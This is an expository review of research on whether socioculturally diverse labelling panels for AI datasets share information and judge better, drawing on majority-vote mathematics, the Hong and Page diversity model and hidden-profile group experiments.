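# Information elaboration in diverse labelling panels: do mixed groups of labellers share, question and judge better?

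## Labelling panels and the claim about diverse groups

A labelling panel is a group of people who decide what an item in a dataset shows or means. The item may be a knee X-ray, a social media post or a chatbot's reply to a person in distress. The panel's answer is the item's label. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use labels as training data, which a system learns from, and as test data, which they score it against. Many panels consist of a few experts.

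Some researchers have suggested that panels whose members differ in gender, ethnicity or nationality may judge better than uniform ones, even when their members know no more about the task. They suggest that people in mixed groups share more of what they know and examine it more closely. Psychologists call this sharing and examining *information elaboration*. They have studied it mostly in student groups, mock juries, artificial markets and workplace teams, and far less in labelling panels.

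### From separate answers to one label

Panel members usually record their own answers before hearing anyone else's, and after that practice varies. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to settle disagreements over photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for damage from diabetes. Three or more graders can vote, and the majority answer stands. Two graders can work separately and have another, usually more senior, settle their disagreements. Or the whole panel can discuss each disputed image until everyone agrees.

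Krause and colleagues used discussion to grade their most important images. Three retina specialists graded the images separately, then discussed every image on which they differed at all. Their agreed grades covered 3,737 images for choosing between versions of the AI system and 1,958 for testing the final one, while the system learned from more than 1.6 million images with grades that took less work to produce. A majority vote of the same three specialists before discussion caught 88.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease in the agreed grades, and the other 11.9% were identified only in discussion. Because that figure takes the agreed grades as correct, it measures how far discussion changed the panel's grades, not whether it made them more accurate.

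Automated judges can now extend the labels of a few people to many new cases. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which experts apply written standards to AI-generated answers about the news. A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements. A larger group handles deeper disagreements between reasonable experts, and votes if it cannot agree. The developers then adjust a language-model judge until it reproduces the experts' labels, and let it grade new answers without the experts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), pairs of hospital specialists review cases separately and then meet to agree on a diagnosis, and 330 of these panel evaluations are used to calibrate a "jury" of language models. A system that imitates a panel can therefore repeat an error in the panel's labels in every verdict it gives.

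### What accuracy means

A panel's accuracy is the share of items on which its label matches the *reference label*, the answer treated as correct. In a laboratory experiment, the reference label can be a fact that the experimenters built into the task. In medical labelling, it is often another panel's verdict, so the score depends on who sat on that panel.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of reference labels can affect measured accuracy. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once unaided and once with a deliberately imperfect AI assistant. Against the labels in the public repository that supplied the images, the assistant raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. One radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images and put 23 of the 50 in the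 grade that counts as indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis. The students' answers were the same in both calculations. The newer labels are not clearly better, because the three readers agreed only weakly before they conferred. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.18 on the full five-grade scale.

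Some tasks have no reference label. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to mental health messages. Agreement was poor on every factor, and worst on replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews the psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible reasons. One put safety first, for instance, while another put keeping the person engaged first. The average of such ratings may be a score that none of the raters would give. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) warns that when the group's average is treated as the truth, a labeller from an affected community may know more about the context of a message than everyone else and still count as biased, because her answer is far from the mean. So the claim that mixed panels are more accurate can be tested only where the reference label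 comes from outside the panel.

### Kinds of diversity

*Sociocultural diversity*, which much of the literature calls "demographic diversity", means differences in social identity, such as gender, ethnicity or nationality. *Cognitive diversity* means differences in knowledge, skills, perspectives or ways of reasoning that bear on the task. The two can go together, as when speakers of a dialect recognise its insults, but neither guarantees the other. For example, three radiologists of different nationalities may have trained from the same textbook.

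A panel can also be diverse in more than one sense, as Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) explain in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*. If a dominant group makes up 40% of a population and three others 20% each, a panel with a quarter of its members from each group is diverse in the egalitarian, or balanced, sense, while one that copies the 40-20-20-20 split is diverse in the representative sense. In the normic sense, a panel is more diverse the further it departs from the dominant group, so a panel with no members of that group, and most of its seats held by a group long excluded from decisions, would score highest. Evidence that balanced groups do well may not apply to panels that are diverse in either of the other senses.

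### The claim and its two pathways

The claim about labelling panels comes from Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021), which draws on philosophy, psychology and organisational research. They write that socioculturally mixed panels of expert labellers "may benefit from better information sharing", weaker pressure to conform and closer critical assessment. They do not say that mixed panels are more accurate, and they warn that diversity brings particular difficulties and trade-offs. They call the subject understudied, and propose that developers begin by routinely reporting who sits on their panels.

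The claim relies on a distinction between two pathways by which sociocultural diversity can improve group judgement. On the *cognitive pathway*, people with different backgrounds bring different task-relevant knowledge, so the group has more to draw on. Labelling hate speech is a clear example, since labellers differ in how well they judge African American English, perhaps partly because of their own identity. The task must be hard enough for the extra knowledge to matter, and that knowledge doesn't help if the answer is obvious or a fixed checklist dictates every step. The group also needs members who have the relevant knowledge, and identity is only a rough guide to who does. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that insight into a form of oppression comes from reflecting on it and resisting it together with others,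 so including members of an oppressed group who have never done this may contribute little.

The *elaboration pathway* works regardless of what the members know. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga trace it to three habits of uniform groups that a mixed group can weaken. People who look alike tend to assume that they know the same things, so they leave things unsaid, whereas visible difference prompts people to assume that they know different things (*expected difference*). People are also reluctant to contradict a group they want to belong to (*normative conformity*), and they trust information from people like themselves more than the evidence warrants (*in-group trust*). The support for each comes from experiments on groups other than labelling panels.

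Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect elaboration to matter most where people interact and either know or guess one another's identities. They use this to reinterpret a 2020 field experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found no sign that female or minority programmers wrote less biased prediction software. Each programmer worked alone on a problem someone else had defined, with the variable names disguised. On Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's reading, elaboration could not occur, and the rigid task left little room for distinctive knowledge. This is a fair reading of the design, but it also means that the experiment doesn't support the pathways.

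Fazelpour and Fleisher observe that labellers commonly work in isolation and a majority vote or an average determines the result, which rules out any gain from interaction. Such a panel might still benefit from its members' different knowledge, but it can benefit from elaboration only if members at least see one another's reasons.

### Elaboration step by step

Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019), in *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, give the most exact account of elaboration. It starts from a group in which some members have knowledge or methods that others lack, and it has three steps. In *communication*, members share these with the others. In *integration*, each listener combines what they hear with what they already know and draws conclusions. In *iteration*, members report those conclusions and the process runs again.

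Three eye doctors, A, B and C, might disagree about a retinal photograph with one small red dot. A and B take the dot for a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and grade the eye as mildly diseased. C has noticed a dot in exactly the same position in other photographs from the same clinic, attributes it to dust on the lens, and grades the eye as healthy. A majority vote would give "mild".

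Suppose instead that the three talk, and C mentions the dust, which is communication. B reasons that dust would stay in the same place from one shot to the next, opens the photograph of the patient's other eye and finds the dot there too. A remembers grading a batch from the same clinic the week before and calling the same dot disease. Both have integrated C's remark with information of their own and reached conclusions that C had not. The iteration begins when they report these conclusions. The panel changes the label to "healthy", and A's earlier batch needs another look. This example is invented, but the problem is common. In the study by Krause and colleagues, image artefacts caused 20% of the errors made by a majority vote of ophthalmologists, and the retina specialists found discussion critical in correcting such mistakes.

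The process can fail at any step. C may keep quiet, assuming that the others have seen the dust and discounted it. Or C may speak, and B may nod without opening the second photograph because A, whom B trusts, has already said "mild". Steel and colleagues would count that as a failure of integration, because B had access to the evidence but never combined it with what C had said. Both failures end in the wrong label, and nobody can tell from the final vote which one occurred. The definition doesn't require agreement, so a group can elaborate information without settling anything, but a labelling panel has to record an answer.

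### Two rival causal pictures

Researchers disagree about how sociocultural diversity affects this process. The more familiar view, called the *double-edged sword*, is that diversity both helps and harms a group. Members with different backgrounds may know different things, which helps the group, but social difference weakens cohesion, meaning the communication, respect, trust and sense of belonging that help a group to work. This view's crucial assumption is that identity benefits a group only through task knowledge. The social scientist Scott Page, whom Steel and colleagues quote, holds that identity has to be "germane to the task" before it can produce any bonus.

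The rival picture, which Steel and colleagues call "diversity can benefit information elaboration", keeps both edges and adds a route from sociocultural diversity to better elaboration that does not pass through knowledge. The claim about labelling panels depends on this added route when the members of a mixed panel know no more than those of a uniform one.

A simplified sum shows how the accounts differ. Let *k* be what a mixed group gains from extra task knowledge, *e* what it gains from better elaboration, and *c* what it loses from weaker cohesion. The net effect of diversity on the group's results is then *k* + *e* − *c*. In the double-edged sword account, *e* is zero.

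Studies of ordinary teams seldom separate the two, because *k* varies along with everything else. In 2015 Lungeanu and Contractor studied research teams in oncofertility, a young field that deals with the fertility of cancer patients. They found that output rose with diversity of knowledge, fell with international mix and was unrelated to gender mix, which is roughly the pattern of the double-edged sword. In 2013 Campbell and colleagues found that papers by mixed-gender teams were cited more, which might reflect better elaboration, wider knowledge or more acquaintances to cite the work. Meta-analyses of such studies tend to find small gains from task-related diversity and effects around zero for sociocultural diversity.

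A clean comparison holds task knowledge equal, so that *k* is zero. Experimenters can do this by handing out the relevant information without regard to identity, or by measuring what members know and correcting for it. Under the double-edged sword, only −*c* then remains, so mixed groups should do worse than uniform ones. Under the rival picture, *e* − *c* remains, so mixed groups may do better. A win for mixed groups would therefore refute the strict double-edged sword, but a loss would not refute the rival picture, because the cost in cohesion could have outweighed the gain in elaboration in that experiment. Defenders of the rival picture need to say in advance when the gain should be larger, or no result could count against them. Steel and colleagues caution that studies of the added route form a small part of diversity research and that it is unclear how well the results will replicate.

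They also draw from it the awkward conclusion that the gain rests on a stereotype if a mixed panel checks its facts more carefully because members assume that someone of another ethnicity must think differently. If members challenge an outsider's claim more readily than an insider's, the gain rests on unequal trust. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect the benefits mainly in inclusive settings where people of every background have an equal say. The two positions are compatible if inclusion makes people willing to speak while they still expect some differences. But a panel that had worked together long enough to stop making such assumptions might lose part of the advantage as well as the friction.

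## What a panel gains from combining votes without discussion

A panel whose members vote separately can be more accurate than its individual members, even without elaboration, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Discussion is worth the experts' time only if it improves on a plain vote.

### Majority votes and shared errors

Suppose five labellers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right when three, four or five labellers are right. There are ten ways to pick which three are right, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36.0%, and the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. With nine such labellers, it would be right 90.1% of the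 time.

The Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem in 1785. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes its classical form, which assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are more often right than wrong, and decide independently. Under these assumptions, larger committees are more reliable than smaller ones, and a very large one is almost certain to be right. Pivato notes that later work extended the theorem to choices among several options, where the most popular answer wins. This extension covers labels such as disease grades.

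Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because labellers often follow the same guidelines, had the same teachers and see the same misleading image. Suppose five labellers, each right 70% of the time, judge independently on half the items and all repeat one shared judgement on the other half. Their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time on the first half and 70% on the second, or 76.8% overall. The shared judgements therefore halve the gain from voting, although each labeller is as accurate as before. Five labellers who are each right only 66% of the time but err independently would do better, at 78.0%. A panel's accuracy depends on both its members' skill and how much their errors overlap.

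Voting lowers accuracy on items that most labellers get wrong. If each labeller is right only 40% of the time on some kind of image, five independent votes produce the right label 31.7% of the time. Dust on a camera lens could cause this if graders mistake it for disease, and adding more graders who make the same mistake would lower the panel's accuracy further.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter when skill varies widely. If three doctors err independently and are right 80%, 75% and 75% of the time, their majority is right about 86% of the time, which beats the best of them. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker doctors often outvote the strong one. In a 2016 study of doctors' independent diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, Kurvers, Wolf and colleagues found that the pooled diagnosis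 beat the best doctor in the group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed widely.

Beating the average member is much easier. Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) recount in *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* that pooled independent judgements have done so in medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and business forecasting, among other fields. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. The crowd's answer ranked, on average, at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so it was better than a typical person's, but roughly a third of individuals did better.

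### Averages and the spread of ratings

Some panels give ratings instead of votes, for instance scoring how harmful a message is from 0 to 10, and the label is the average. The *diversity prediction theorem*, which Scott Page introduced, relates the error of that average to the members' own errors. Let *θ* be the true value, *s* a member's rating and *c* the panel's average:

(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*s* − *θ*)² − average of (*s* − *c*)²

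The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their ratings. This is because each member's error, *s* − *θ*, is the sum of *s* − *c* and *c* − *θ*. When we square that sum and average over the members, the cross term is zero because the distances from the average add up to zero.

Here are three panels rating an item whose true value is 6:

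| Ratings | Average | Average squared individual error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 4 |

The members of the panel that gave 7, 8 and 9 are individually more accurate than those of the panel that gave 4, 7 and 10, but their average is further from the truth. All three rated the item too high, so their errors did not cancel. In the other panel, one member's low rating offset the others' high ones.

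More spread does not necessarily mean less error. The ratings in the bottom row are four times as spread out as 7, 8 and 9, but the panel's error is the same because the individual errors grew by exactly as much as the spread. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes the general point that the theorem is an identity, true of any set of numbers, so it cannot show that adding diversity to a real group will reduce its error. That depends on what happens to individual accuracy at the same time.

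Errors have less room to cancel when the label is a category than when it is a number. A yes-or-no item has only one wrong answer, so one member's mistake cannot offset another's. Different errors help only if members go wrong on different items. *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf, 2026) cites simulations by Keuschnigg and Ganser (2017) that are consistent with this. In those simulations, diversity was crucial mainly when a group averaged numerical predictions, and it mattered much less when the group chose among a few options by plurality vote.

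### Hong and Page's model

Neither calculation settles whether a varied group of weaker members can beat a group of the strongest ones. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that it can, using a computer model of people searching for a good solution. By diversity, Hong and Page meant cognitive diversity, or differences in how people represent and tackle a problem. They acknowledged that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust, but left both out of the model.

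The problem in their model is to find a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or *agent*, is a search rule consisting of three different whole numbers from 1 to 12. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) that starts at point 194 checks the point one step ahead, 195, and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same with the point four steps ahead of its current point, then eleven, and then starts again with one. It stops when none of its three numbers leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starting points.

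Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. The group gets stuck only at a point that no member can improve on.

Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible rules by score and compared the ten best with ten drawn at random. In one typical run, the best rules averaged 87.1 on their own and the random ones 85.6, but the random rules scored higher as a group, with 94.7 against 93.2. Over 50 trials, the random group averaged 94.53 and the best group 92.56. The random group's lead grew when rules could use numbers up to 20 (96.08 against 93.52) and shrank when the groups had 20 members instead of ten (94.72 against 93.78).

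The high scorers lost because they resembled one another. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). On one ring, all nine of the best rules contained both 4 and 12, so where one of those agents got stuck, the others tended to get stuck too. Together, the random agents had more numbers to try, and their group won on 97.6% of the study's 1,000 rings.

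Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the result. Its main conditions are that no agent always finds the best point, and that some agent can find an improvement from any point that isn't the best. When the theorem's conditions hold, a large enough group drawn at random from a big enough pool will beat an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

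The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She gave a counterexample showing that the theorem can fail unless every point has a different value. Even with that condition added, she argued, the theorem is trivial. Its conditions imply that all the agents together always find the best point and that no single agent always does. They also imply that many copies of one agent do no better than one copy, and the theorem lets one draw unlimited copies.

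Thompson illustrated this with six agents, one for each face of a die. A group picked at random by fifty throws will very probably include every agent and so find the best point. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and the fifty best agents are picked from the results, they will very probably all be copies of the single best agent, and that group sometimes fails. An employer or panel organiser cannot pick the same applicant several times, so the theorem is no guide to choosing five labellers from a list of thirty.

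Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but credited it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. She built groups that were as diverse as possible on their measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She reasoned that if diversity caused the success, the most diverse groups should have done best.

Grim and colleagues trace this result to a flaw in the measure. It compares rules position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same numbers. A group can therefore score as highly diverse and still have few numbers to try. When Grim and colleagues chose agents who together covered as many numbers as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. This is strong evidence against the appeal to randomness, and Singer's (2019) *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the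 same conclusion. It does not make the theorem sound practical advice, and Grim and colleagues base the case on the simulation instead.

They also raise a problem that matters more for labelling. Because the values on each ring are random, a rule that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the "best" agents are merely lucky. An expert, however, has lasting skill. A radiologist who reads this week's X-rays well can be expected to read next week's well too.

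Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring by giving random values only to points some distance apart and joining them with straight lines. Neighbouring points then had similar values, and skill carried over from one ring to another. Once the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, the group of best agents narrowly beat random groups. At a spacing of six, the scores were 0.760 and 0.756 on a scale up to 1. Random groups regained the lead when the rules could draw on a wider range of numbers, such as 1 to 24 at a spacing of eight. The best agents had an advantage when groups were small, which is relevant to panels of three or five.

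Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models provide no reliable evidence of whether and when diversity beats ability. The results support the modest claim that a group of the best individuals need not be the best group.

### Skill against variety on yes-or-no questions

Labellers usually sort items into a few categories rather than search thousands of options for the best one, and Duijf built a model for that task. Each of 13 or 17 sources gives evidence for one of two answers, and some sources are more reliable than others. Each person consults five sources and adopts the answer that most of them support. Duijf compared teams of the nine most accurate people with diverse teams of nine, whose members' sources overlapped as little as possible. In the version closest to a silent panel,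 the nine report only their answers and the majority wins.

Diverse teams won when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average. Expert teams won when the average was 55% or 60%, and were slightly ahead at 65%. The experts had chosen the same good sources, so they rarely disagreed, and their majority was never more than 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best expert alone. Expert teams still won when their members were individually more accurate than the diverse team's members by more than about eight points. When the lead was smaller, the diverse team's independence outweighed it. Letting members share their evidence as well as answers changed the winner in only one of the ten settings.

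On this model, an organiser with a pool of novices and a hard task should pick the most skilled. With a pool of competent specialists, it makes more sense to look for people who rely on different evidence. Duijf chose the model's numbers for simplicity and did not fit them to data, so they are not estimates for any real panel.

### Do socially mixed crowds make different errors?

None of these results involves gender, ethnicity or nationality, so they apply to sociocultural diversity only if people from different groups tend to make different mistakes. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, worked out that such differences improve a crowd's average estimate only if social identity predicts people's judgements, its effect is at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates fall on opposite sides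 of the truth.

The gain from mixing social groups depends on how much their average ratings differ. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight people rate a message whose true score is 6, and that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2. If one group averages 5.75 and the other 6.25, the expected squared error is 0.56 for eight people from one group and 0.50 for four from each. If the groups average 5 and 7, the error is 1.50 for a single-group panel and 0.50 for a mixed one. But if both groups rate too high, averaging 6.5 and 7, the mixed panel's error is 1.06, compared with 0.75 for eight people from the group nearer the truth.

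De Oliveira and Nisbett then looked for these conditions in seven survey studies. Participants made nine kinds of judgement, including predictions of the points in a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates, and ratings of two dozen books. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018), the researchers formed each crowd by averaging the answers of eight randomly selected participants, and compared homogeneous crowds with diverse ones. The conditions seldom held, and although diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate, the margin was typically very small.

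In an earlier poster by the same psychologists, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, most participants wrongly picked the mixed crowd as the more accurate, with 58% doing so on a political question, 56% on football and 84% on attendance at a concert. Participants also guessed how each social group had answered, and they exaggerated the differences. When the researchers averaged these guesses as if they were real answers, mixed crowds were still no more accurate on politics or football, but they cut the error on the concert by about a quarter.

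The participants were members of the public estimating numbers, so the result may not hold for specialist labelling, and Nisbett cautioned that some social factors correlate with some judgements. But the participants did not talk to each other, so the studies are a fair test of what mixing identities adds when estimates are averaged without discussion.

Evidence from twins suggests that two people must be very alike before their errors overlap noticeably. In two studies, Barneron and colleagues asked 602 young Israeli twins to estimate the number of candies in photographed jars. Each twin worked alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates in pairs. Unrelated pairs were more accurate than identical twins by 0.11 standard deviations in each study, though the difference was only just statistically significant in the first. Unrelated pairs did no better than fraternal twins, who share a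 home and about half their genes. If siblings' errors differ as much as strangers' do on such a task, sharing a nationality is unlikely to make errors much more alike.

People's errors can be less alike when they use different methods of judgement. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports experiments that led some people to judge intuitively and others analytically. Errors were less alike between people using different approaches than between people using the same one. Crowds that combined the two approaches were more accurate than all-analytical crowds, even in an experiment where individual analytical judgements were more accurate than intuitive ones.

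When a panel votes without discussion, mixing labellers of different identities helps only if it makes their errors differ. This is more likely when they label hate speech than when specialists with the same training read X-rays.

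## How mixed groups share information

Discussion can improve on a vote when members combine the facts behind their conclusions. Groups often fail to do this because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows. If expecting others to differ helps groups in the way its proponents think, visibly mixed groups should combine their facts more often.

### A unanimous panel that is wrong

Suppose three labellers, A, B and C, must decide whether a message in a neighbourhood chat is harmless or a threat. It wishes everyone at number 14 a lovely weekend and ends with a smiling face. All three notice the friendly wording and the smile. Each also knows one fact that the others don't:

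| Labeller | Clues for "harmless" | Clue for "threat" | Verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friendly wording, smiling face | The recipient never told the sender his address | Harmless |
| B | Friendly wording, smiling face | A local gang uses "lovely weekend" as a warning | Harmless |
| C | Friendly wording, smiling face | The same account threatened someone last month | Harmless |

If every clue carries the same weight, each labeller sees two clues for "harmless" and one for "threat", and says "harmless". Together they hold three clues for "threat" and two for "harmless". Psychologists call such a task a *hidden profile*, because members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

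All three members of this panel vote "harmless", so no way of counting the votes can correct its judgement, even one that gives more weight to confident members. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. A confidence-weighted vote convicts the suspect, but the group may acquit if its members share all their evidence.

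### Why common knowledge dominates

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that discussion works like a biased sample of what the members know. Members mention only some of what they know, and a fact that several of them know is more likely to come up than one that only a single member knows.

Let *p* be the chance that a member who knows a fact mentions it, and *n* the number of members who know it. If members act independently, the chance that none of them mentions it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore

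1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.3, a clue that all three labellers know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, compared with 30% for a clue that only one knows.

The panel's chance of correcting the label is much lower than 30%. If A hears B's private clue but not C's, A has two clues on each side and no reason to prefer "threat". Each member needs to hear both of the others' private clues, so most of the panel will have more evidence for "threat" than against it only if the panel shares all three. That happens 2.7% of the time at *p* = 0.3 and 21.6% at *p* = 0.6. Even at *p* = 0.9, the panel misses at least one clue in more than a quarter of cases.

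Adding members who know only the shared facts makes the imbalance worse. With six labellers, a clue known to all comes up 88.2% of the time, while a clue known to only one still comes up 30% of the time. According to research summarised in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups tend to spend a greater proportion of their discussion on shared facts and don't necessarily decide better.

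Stasser and Titus described another bias towards facts that support what members already prefer. People recall such facts more easily and feel they are supposed to argue for their own choice. In a hidden profile, both biases favour the same facts, because the facts all members share gave everyone the wrong preference.

Repetition probably adds to the problem. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) reports three experiments in which people gave extra weight to points they had heard repeatedly, even after an explicit warning to ignore the repetition. A labeller who hears about the smiling face three times may treat it as more than one clue.

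### The caucus experiment and its successors

Stasser and Titus tested their account on 228 psychology students, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. They designed one candidate to be the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while each of his rivals had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones, so the group could put together all the information only by talking.

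Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were split among members. Discussion did not correct members' first impressions when the facts were split. Support for the best candidate fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after it in one version of the split, and from 21% to 17% in the other. Only seven of these groups chose the best candidate, and each had started with at least two members who favoured that candidate.

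The experimenters had told all the participants that other members might have information they lacked, but this general warning did not get them to share the facts. If we expect visible differences between members of a mixed panel to do so, we need to explain why they would work better than the warning. One possible explanation is that a general warning gives members no reason to think that a particular fact is new to a particular person.

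In one version of the split, the experimenters created disagreement by arranging the facts so that half of each group would lean towards one inferior candidate and half towards the other. They expected this to make members look harder at the evidence. Two of these 17 groups (12%) chose the best candidate, against five of the 21 groups (24%) steered towards a single inferior candidate. With so few groups, the experiment can't show that disagreement did harm, but it gives no sign that it helped.

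In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. They found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two further results from that meta-analysis. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of its private information a group shared, and of 0.25 with how far the discussion focused on private rather than common facts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. How much private information a group shares seems to matter more than how far its discussion favours that information over common facts.

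Winquist and Larson's (1998) *Information pooling* reports a compatible result from a single experiment in which groups of three worked out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts everyone had, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

In an earlier and broader meta-analysis, *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including workplace teams as well as laboratory groups. The preference for discussing common facts was large, at 0.69 on a scale where equal time for common and private facts would give roughly zero. It was 0.86 on tasks where nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct, though only four studies measured it there. Deciding whether a message is hateful is closer to that kind of task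 than deciding whether a bone is broken, so the preference may be stronger in panels that label messages.

Sharing information had an overall correlation of 0.42 with team performance. The correlation was 0.51 when somebody rated how well the team had done, and 0.21 for objective measures such as profits or scores in a simulation. Some of the apparent benefit of sharing may therefore arise because teams that talk openly make a good impression.

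Better sharing also helps only up to a point, because people tend to judge new facts by whether they fit the choice they have already made. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and colleagues that, for this reason alone, almost half of groups would still fail a hidden profile if their members exchanged every fact. Such groups would complete the communication part of elaboration but not the integration part, and a mixed panel that only talked more would still face this problem.

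### Expected difference

In the sampling formula, *p*, the chance that a member mentions a fact, is fixed. In practice it depends partly on what the speaker thinks the listeners know. If A and C seem to be from B's part of town, B may not mention the gang's phrase, assuming they have already recognised it and decided that it doesn't matter. If C looks like an outsider, B is more likely to explain it. Expected difference therefore raises *p* for private facts. If it raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 for all three labellers, the chance that every private clue is mentioned would rise from 2.7% to 21.6%, which is still low.

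*When surface and deep-level diversity collide* (Phillips and Loyd, 2006) reviews a series of experiments showing that people expect those who are like them to share their opinions. In one, Allen and Wilder (1979) divided students into two groups, supposedly by which paintings they liked. The students assumed that members of their own group agreed with them more than members of the other group did, about politics as well as art. Chen and Kenrick (2002) found the same pattern with sexual orientation and opinions on topics such as the death penalty.

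However, these experiments measured what people assumed about one another, not what they then said, so they don't show whether the assumptions lead to better sharing. People may explain more to someone who seems different, or they may not bother because they feel less at ease or doubt that the other person will understand. Only experiments on group discussion can show which tendency is stronger.

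### Experiments that control who knows what

A fair test varies how alike the members seem and controls who gets which facts. Phillips, Northcraft and Neale (2006) came closest to this in *Surface-Level Diversity and Decision-Making in Groups*. They gave a hidden profile to groups of three that were either racially uniform or racially mixed. Members of the uniform groups thought their own information was less unique, and they spent less time on the task. The mixed groups generally performed better. Expected difference predicts the gap in perceived uniqueness, which is the best evidence that the assumption operates during a real discussion. It doesn't prove that the assumption caused the better decisions, because the mixed groups may have spent longer on the task for other reasons, such as wanting to be polite or to avoid seeming dismissive.

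The experimenters also let some groups find out beforehand what their members had in common beneath the surface. This made people feel more similar and like one another more, particularly in the uniform groups, which then performed slightly better. The mixed groups did not benefit, so opening a mixed panel's first session with an exercise about shared interests probably won't improve its labels.

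A frequently cited 2004 experiment by Phillips, Mannix, Neale and Gruenfeld varied who held unique facts in groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. In some groups, the stranger held the unique facts and the two acquaintances had the same information. In the others, one acquaintance held unique facts and the other had the same information as the stranger. Groups used their information better and made better decisions when the stranger held the unique facts.

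Every group in that experiment had the same social make-up, so the experiment did not compare mixed groups with uniform ones. Groups did better when the person who seemed different also knew something different, a match that the researchers called *congruence*. When they repeated the comparison with groups of four, congruence helped if a single member held the minority information, but made no difference if the group consisted of two pairs.

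Suppose a panel has two members of one nationality and one of another, and exactly one of the three knows a crucial fact. If nationality has no bearing on who knows it, the member who differs in nationality will know it only a third of the time. The other two thirds of the time, the panel is in the less favourable position, because the fact is known by one of the two compatriots, who expect each other to think alike. Phillips also found in *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* (2003) that people respond best when social differences and differences of opinion coincide, even if the social difference has nothing to do with the task.

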